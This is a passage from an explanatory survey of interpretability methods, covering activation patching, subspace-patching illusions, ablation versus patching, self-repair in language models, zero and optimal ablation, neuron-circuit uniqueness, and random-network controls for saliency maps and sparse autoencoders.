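| Noise, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Measuring effects by probability missed the negative name mover because a probability cannot fall below zero, whereas a logit difference has no lower limit. After replacement, the probability of "Mary" was already down to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching this head lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection.

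Most name movers are missing from every row because the researchers corrupted the second "John". Changing that word mainly traces which position the model should copy from. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted "Mary" and the first "John", which traces the names themselves, almost every combination of settings found all three name movers.

Noise can also push the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce. In clean runs, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Replacement preserved this pattern with the names reversed, but noise split the attention, with 26% going to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement and the logit difference, and they suggest restoring single layers first and corrupting different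 words. They don't call the noise results wrong, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

### Patching along a direction

All of these experiments replaced the whole activation of a component. A property may instead correspond to a single direction, so researchers also patch along one direction and leave everything else unchanged. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

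patched B = B + (v·A − v·B)v

where v·A is the amount of A's activation that lies along v. A method called distributed alignment search finds the direction automatically, by adjusting v until the patch changes the output as intended.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that such a search can find directions the model doesn't use. A simplified version of their example has three activations, which are (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The network's output is the second activation plus the third, so it is 1 on A and 0 on B, and the third activation causes the difference. The first activation also differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on both inputs.

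Now we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. A's component along v is 2/√2 = √2, and B's is 0. The patch adds √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0) to B, and the output becomes 1.

| Copied from A into B | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third number | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second numbers | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

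The last patch is as successful as the first if judged by the output alone, but it works by turning a difference in the first number into a change in the second, which was 0 on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. Copying both numbers in full has no effect because A's second number is 0.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers read it in layers 9 and 10. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in this MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, that could be patched to make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. They measured how much each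 patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
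| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like (1, 1, 0) in the small example. Most of its effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP doesn't help at all. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. (Every direction there reaches some later component, so for this test Makelov and colleagues counted as disconnected whatever the three name movers don't read.)

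An MLP has plenty of room for disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is good evidence that the search can succeed without anything the MLP learned in training.

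The same mechanism may explain the results of Hase and colleagues. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit was nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When the disconnected part of that direction was removed, the intervention had almost no effect. ROME can thus change an answer by activating a dormant pathway through an MLP, whether or not that MLP stored the fact. This undermines the use of successful edits to locate facts, but it is not an objection to ROME as an editing tool, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

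### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so even a direction the network uses will usually have a disconnected part.

To show this, they apply the test to the direction that both sides accept as the real signal, and it looks partly illusory too. In the three-number example, this direction is (0, 0, 1), which is the sum of (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5). The second of these does not affect the output because its numbers cancel. Patching with only (0, 0.5, 0.5) gives an output of 0.5, half of the original effect. In the network that Wu and colleagues analyse, where the second number counts double, only 20% of the effect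 remains.

However, the calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length, whereas the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. When (0, 0.5, 0.5) is rescaled to length 1, the patch recovers the full output of 1. Rescaling also restores the full effect in Wu and colleagues' network, although they state that it would make the loss larger. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, so we can't tell from a network with a single output number whether the test is sound. The evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP and the residual stream gave very different results, is more informative.

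Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since their own work often changes far more, such as about 85% in a study of the model Alpaca. They also point out that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about the metric, but it hardly applies here, because the model starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference lowers them to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

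The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only force one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the search performs with proper training and test data. The name experiment doesn't have this flaw, because its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

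The two sides largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they changed 4% of answers through the MLP and 70% through the residual stream. The two sides disagree about what a successful patch along a direction shows. Wu and colleagues consider it a discovery about the network's causal structure, even if ordinary inputs don't reveal that structure. Makelov and colleagues think an explanation should describe the route the model takes when nobody intervenes.

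In the small example, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 gives an output of −1, the opposite of the effect of (1, 1, 0)/√2. One can therefore say either that the first two numbers play no part in the output or that they contain two signals that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that both readings are possible but consider cancellation unlikely in real models. It would have to be almost exact and occur in many MLPs, since they expect such directions in any MLP between two components that exchange information.

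For claims about how a model normally works, Makelov and colleagues have the better case. The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 shows that the network can be made to output 1 this way, but on input A it outputs 1 because of the third number. In the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) interpret the example the same way, and add that a direction can still be useful for controlling a model when the explanation of how the model works is wrong. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where no information can bypass the patch at that token, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

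## Why ablation and patching give different answers

Ablation and patching can give opposite impressions of the same unit. Suppose two units, A and B, are on for cats and off for everything else. The table compares a network that outputs "cat" when either unit is on (A OR B) with one that outputs "cat" only when both are on (A AND B).

| Experiment | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat picture, A switched off | "cat" | "not cat" |
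| Cat picture, both switched off | "not cat" | "not cat" |
| Dog picture, A switched on | "cat" | "not cat" |
| Dog picture, both switched on | "cat" | "cat" |

Noising (the first two rows) starts from a run with every unit on, so it detects a unit only if the others can't produce the behaviour without it. Denoising (the last two rows) starts with every unit off, so it detects a unit only if that unit can produce the behaviour without the others.

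We can also calculate how much the two results will differ. Let Y(a, b) be 1 if the network answers "cat" and 0 if it doesn't, where a and b are each 1 when their unit is on.

effect of noising A = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

effect of denoising A = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

difference = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) − Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)

For the OR the difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the output were the sum A + B, it would be 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Noising and denoising therefore agree when the effect of A doesn't depend on the state of B. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes how to measure this contrast in a language model, with an S-inhibition head from the name task as A and a name mover head as B. The researcher has to patch the S-inhibition head and also set the name mover's output by hand, because the name mover would otherwise recompute its output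 using the patched head's output.

The direction of patching also affects scores. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) uses noising to define the effect that passes through a component, so a study that uses denoising can give the same component a different score.

Ablating pairs of components would reveal the OR relationship, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Searching for three-way redundancy would mean testing 487,344 triples.

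When a circuit's components are in different layers, a successful denoising patch can show where the needed information comes together without showing which components produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because restoring the head leaves "Peace" corrupted, while the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of everything before it.

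Ablation and patching can also give different answers about which layer of a trained network matters most. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. For head 2 in each layer, ablation had its largest effect at layer 0 and patching at layer 6. For heads 0 and 1, both methods had their largest effects at layers 12 to 13. On a second dataset, ablating head 2 had its largest effect at layer 16.

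### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are a well-known case of OR-like redundancy. They act mainly when the name mover heads are missing, so ablating one of them in the intact model reveals little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads other than the three name movers and tested how well the ranking picked out the eight known backups. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one gave an AUROC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the name movers were removed gave 0.94.

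McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was responsible, since it switches off random parts of a network during training and could encourage the network to develop backup components.

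Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's chosen token, with all other layers held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is the opposite of what one would expect, because ablation also deprives later layers of information, which should make the total effect at least as large.

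Two responses in later layers explain the gap. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one contributed more to the chosen token. In one example, layer 20 made up for layer 18. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the chosen token's logit, also lowered it less. Over 1,209 factual prompts, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers.

A weak ablation effect can have different causes. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output that is the sum of a component x and a later component f. Ablating x changes nothing in either of two cases. In the first, f always equals −x, so the output is always 0. In the second, f is normally 0 and x provides the whole output, but f supplies the missing value whenever x is ablated.

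### How large and how noisy self-repair is

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

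For each head, Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

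Some self-repair occurs even when no other component changes its output. Before a model computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by this smaller size leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the stream enough to scale up the remainder by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, and they describe the figure as a rough guide.

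Individual neurons that cancel part of a head's output account for some of the rest. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama 7B, the strongest such neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

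Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent repair is opposition of this kind, already present before ablation. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the core neurons' signal in steps instead of deleting it. On their scale, +1 is the normal signal, 0 is the midpoint between the signals for a true and a false statement, and −1 is the signal for the opposite statement.

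A backup that switches on should stay flat until the core signal is weak and then rise, while a component that always opposes the core should change in a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components and found that 68 had a reliable slope, with 52 opposing the core and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at the half steps fairly well, with an out-of-sample R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same rule, all opposing the core.

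This is good evidence against a single sharp switch, but each point on the lines is an average, and backups that switch on at different levels for different prompts could also average out to roughly a line. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures are hard to compare because the first comes from selected components on a true-or-false task and the second from whole heads on ordinary text.

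If Ahmad and colleagues are right, ablation correctly measures a head's net contribution in these cases. A head that adds x and always triggers a change of −0.7x elsewhere has a net contribution of 0.3x, so ablating it removes 0.3x. It would be a mistake to read 0.3x as the size of the head's own output, which is x.

Self-repair does limited harm to circuit searches. Rushing and Nanda point out that such a search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if repair hides most of their effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified, because repair can hide much more of one component's effect than of another's.

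### A direction shared by many units

Redundancy can also extend over so many units that even ablating pairs would miss it. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which some units compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separated function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating its output changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats (the usual measure of this loss).

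Oskin then removed the direction that encodes this distinction from the layer's whole output, and so from every unit that contributed to it. The loss rose 148 times as much as it did after removing a random direction of the same size. For a direction that tracked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. The model therefore relies on these distinctions but not on any one of the units that carry them. As with the probes that remove a concept, the direction may include correlated information, so some of the increase might not be due to the distinction itself.

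### A theorem about patching and ablation

Ablation and patching can give different results even when no component responds to another. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a simplified network that sums its components' contributions and answers according to the sign of the total.

In a version of Khemais's example with two components, each contributes −0.5 on one input, for a total of −1, and 1 on a second input, for a total of 2. Patching either component from the second input into the first gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting either component from the first input gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged.

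In general, if the output reads a component with weight β, then

patching changes the total by β × (value on the other input − value on this input)

ablation changes the total by −β × (value on this input)

Patching depends on how much a component's value differs between the two inputs, while ablation depends on its value on one of them. Khemais proves that neither quantity limits the size of the other. Ablation can also change the answer when patching does not. Suppose the first component is −2 on both inputs, and the second is 1 on the first input and 3 on the second. The totals are −1 and 1. Patching the first component does nothing, because its value is the same on both inputs, but deleting it raises the first total from −1 to 1 and flips the answer.

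The theorem assumes that deleting one component leaves all the others unchanged, which is not generally true of a transformer. Khemais compared the simplified theory with small transformers trained on an artificial task. Over 39 ablations, the theory's predictions got worse as components interacted more (rank correlation −0.83). The theorem is therefore most useful as a proof that ablation and patching can disagree without self-repair.

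In the theorem, "ablation" also means deleting a component's contribution, which in this network is the same as setting it to zero. Replacing the component with its value on another input would make the effect depend on a contrast again. Ablation and patching therefore seem to conflict partly because ablation here uses zero, while patching uses values that the component actually takes.

### When zero ablation exaggerates importance

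Redundancy makes ablation understate a component's importance. Zero ablation can also overstate it through spoofing. For example, zeroing a constant unit broke the three-unit network described earlier. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation partly because of this risk, and they also found its results noisy.

On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, an activation of zero can be far from neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. The midpoint, 2, favours neither answer. Their scale converts an activation of 3 to +1, 2 to 0 and 1 to −1, so an activation of zero becomes −2. Zeroing the neuron on a true statement therefore removes its evidence for "true" and also adds a signal for "false" twice as strong as the one the false statement produces.

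Averages can be unrealistic too. A unit that is always either −1 or +1 has a mean of 0, a value it never takes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that replacing activations with zeros or means moves a model too far from activations that can occur. Resampling avoids impossible values for the unit, but the new value can still conflict with the rest of the prompt.

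Li and Janson measured how much these problems matter by applying optimal ablation to GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLPs on the name task. They replaced each component's output with a constant, starting at its mean activation and adjusting it by gradient descent to minimize the model's loss. For the median component, the remaining loss was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. The optimal constant carries no information about the prompt either, so the extra loss from the other methods is all spoofing, which accounts for nearly 90% of the damage from zero ablation for a typical component in this task.

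The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared the component rankings from optimal and zero ablation with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which copies activations from a similar prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation also narrowed down where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing, but hid the subject with an optimal constant instead of random noise. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the optimal constant.

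Optimal ablation reduces the harm from unsuitable replacement values but doesn't eliminate it, since even the best constant may carry some misleading information. It also doesn't help with redundancy. In the OR network, ablating A on a cat picture does no damage, whichever constant replaces A, because B still produces "cat".

### Twelve neurons that passed the usual checks

A group of neurons can pass several standard tests even though the evidence for its importance depends on zero ablation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons from two layers, mainly because zeroing them lowered the margin, which is the logit difference between the right and wrong options. Yavuz then changed these neurons only at the last token of the prompt.

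| Intervention | Fall in the margin (median) |
|---|---|
| Zero the 12 chosen neurons | 27% |
| Zero 12 random neurons | 0% |
| Give the 12 chosen neurons their average values on other capital questions | 0% |
| Give them their values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Give them their values from another question with the other correct letter | −1% (a slight rise) |

The evidence for these neurons looks strong in the rows before the last three. Their effects are almost perfectly additive, with the sum of the single-neuron effects explaining about 99% of the variation across all 4,096 subsets of the group. Rewording the questions hardly changes the ranking of the subsets, and zeroing the same 12 neurons on ten new questions lowers the margin by 24%.

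Swapping the neurons' activations has no effect because they barely change from question to question. An activation typically differs from its average on the other questions by only 0.12, while its typical size is 2.53. In Khemais's terms, the neurons have a high level and almost no contrast. The answer depends on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital.

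A constant offset should also pass the other tests. The neurons' contributions to it add up, and it is the same for every question, so its effect carries over to new ones. Random neurons were a poor control for this because they differ from the chosen group in more than the information they carry about capitals. Swapping in values from other questions directly tests whether the chosen group supplies only a constant offset.

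### Every subset of a group that changes the answer

Yavuz's second study started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about the villain of *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The demonstration shows that the group matters, but it doesn't show how many of its neurons are needed.

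Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. For each question that a model could answer reliably, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about who the main character is. An answer counts as flipped if the model then gives the first-step answer a higher logit than the right one. With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets.

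| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Median size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 never flipped an answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subsets had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. The last column counts questions for which two subsets with no shared neurons each flip the answer. A researcher who found only one of these subsets could have reported it as the mechanism.

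Separate subsets don't have to be separate mechanisms, though. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 5, any six neurons flip the answer, so two halves of the group can each flip it. If the margin starts at 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight overlap. The effects Yavuz measured were roughly additive, so this may explain much of the result. It also fits the finding that separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data.

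These neurons are more specific than those in the first study. Patching all 12 lowered the margin on their own questions by a median of 152% to 189%, and any drop above 100% flips the answer. Patching the same neurons on other questions lowered it by only 9% to 18%. However, copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect could therefore come from disrupting the right answer, and only part of it from information about Simba.

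The search covered only 12 neurons per question, chosen largely for their individual effects, so it can't rule out sufficient groups elsewhere in the model. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the logits, without checking what the model would write. For the *Lion King* question, Yavuz did check the model's written answers for four of Qwen3-1.7B's four-neuron subsets. Each made the model answer "Simba", and all four contained the same two neurons.

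## Controls with random networks: saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

Yavuz compared the chosen neurons with random neurons from the same trained model. A broader control repeats the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if a method explains it as convincingly as it does the trained one, the explanation isn't evidence about what training produced. Le and colleagues used this control in 2011, when they searched an untrained copy of their network for face detectors and found only weak ones.

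### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that seem to matter for a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for a class changes with each pixel. If a network's score is 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient is (3, −2) for every input, so the map depends entirely on the weights.

Several methods modify the gradient, mostly to get clearer pictures:

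- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank baseline and the real image, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.
- Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the layers.
- GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions.

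In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy passed 95%. These networks could only guess on new images, so a map that looks the same for them as for a network trained on the correct labels can't explain how an image relates to its correct label.

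| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changed | map changed |
| GradCAM | map changed | map changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | outline remained, signs changed | outline remained, signs changed |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | some change, but still highlighted most of the digit |

Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

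Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so the outline of an image can remain visible even when the network is random. Suppose an image has two black pixels and two white ones, with values (0, 0, 1, 1). If the trained network's gradient is (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.2), gradient × input gives (0, 0, 0.8, −0.2). If the random network's gradient is (−0.6, 0.4, −0.7, 0.3), it gives (0, 0, −0.7, 0.3). Both maps mark the white pixels and leave the black ones blank, although the signs are reversed. In Inception v3, a large image classifier, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. But when they took the signs into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

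*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the random-network test depends on the images. When a picture contains a single object, maps for a trained and a random network may both outline it because there is nothing else to outline. The paper therefore used images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each network's maps highlighted the object that network had learned to name, and they looked different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) is closer to the original results. It compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to random weights.

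Guided backpropagation maps of ordinary photographs stayed the same when the network lost everything it had learned, so they were never evidence of what it had learned. The objection is correct that failing on one set of images doesn't make a method useless on all others, so researchers need to run the control on the same kind of data as the claim.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The same question arises for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe a network's internal activations instead of its inputs. Researchers developed them for language models because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

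It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations, z₁, z₂ and so on, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each one by that feature's direction, d₁, d₂ and so on, and adds the results together with a constant b:

reconstruction = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Training adjusts both parts to reduce

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, and a larger λ makes fewer features active. Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest feature activations. The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features to represent the 2,304 activations in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with between 80 and 320 features active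 at a time.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct x exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second. The loss doesn't depend on whether the network's later layers use the direction (0.6, 0.8), so a feature can be an efficient description of the activations without affecting the output.

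A trained SAE's features come without descriptions. To describe a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most, and a language model summarizes what they share. Relying on the most activating texts also misled researchers who interpreted BERT's neurons. Researchers then check the description by having a second language model use it to predict which other texts activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 50 texts that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 that did not, and used the accuracy of the predictions as the feature's interpretability score.

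This is a better check than reading only the top examples, but the score still measures response selectivity, or how well a description predicts the feature's activity. Unit C in the three-unit network is active only for cats, so it would score 100% even though it has no effect on the output.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network control to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

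- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
- the model at its original starting weights, before any training
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a word occurred

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each SAE. It then read texts with certain words marked and judged from the description whether those words activated the feature.

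In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap was smaller in larger models. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data gave similar results.

Word identity probably explains much of this. A random network still gives "small" a consistent starting vector, and multiplying it by random weights doesn't erase the difference between "small" and other words. An SAE can find a feature for "small", and a language model can easily describe it. In the noise control, "small" has a different vector each time, so there is no feature for it. Heap and colleagues also found, in toy experiments, that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They don't determine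 which effect matters more.

Trained models differed from random ones in how many different words activated each feature. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to one word or a few, such as "tasks" or "trainers", and those that responded to more words usually had worse descriptions. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. Averaging the description scores hid this difference, because a feature for a single word and a feature for an abstract idea can both score 0.9.

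Individual labels may also be too broad. One feature in the trained model was labeled "nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business", but its three strongest examples all contained the phrase "Economic Development". These examples would fit a feature for that phrase just as well as one for the broader topic.

Heap and colleagues' finding means that a feature's interpretability score can't by itself show that the feature was learned. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Earlier researchers had found that in board games, where words in the input can't explain the result, SAEs recover meaningful structure much better from trained transformers than from random ones.

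### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. One version had fixed random feature directions, and another had a random encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The editing scores below measure how well an SAE can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

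| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different SAE designs (JumpReLU and BatchTopK). On interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

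The paper's main claim, that random baselines match trained SAEs, rests largely on the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a perpendicular direction chosen by training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. Reconstruction and editing were clearly worse with fully random directions or a random encoder.

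The evidence against probing scores is stronger. A probe that used the single best feature for each concept was 70% accurate with fully random directions, the same as with a fully trained SAE, and 65% accurate with a random encoder. Guessing would give 50%. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. The same problem inflated the results of Le and colleagues' search for face neurons.

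Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true features.

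Other tests from 2026 do separate trained SAEs from random controls. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a paper on predicting clinical trial results, compared SAE features with random directions in the same layer of a language model. About half of all random directions are active on any given word, so the paper kept only the 24 strongest activations from each set to make the comparison fair. The SAE features scored higher on every measure compared. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tried several scores on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. TAPAScore fell almost to zero on both controls, but CKNNA was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Random baselines are therefore also useful for choosing a score.

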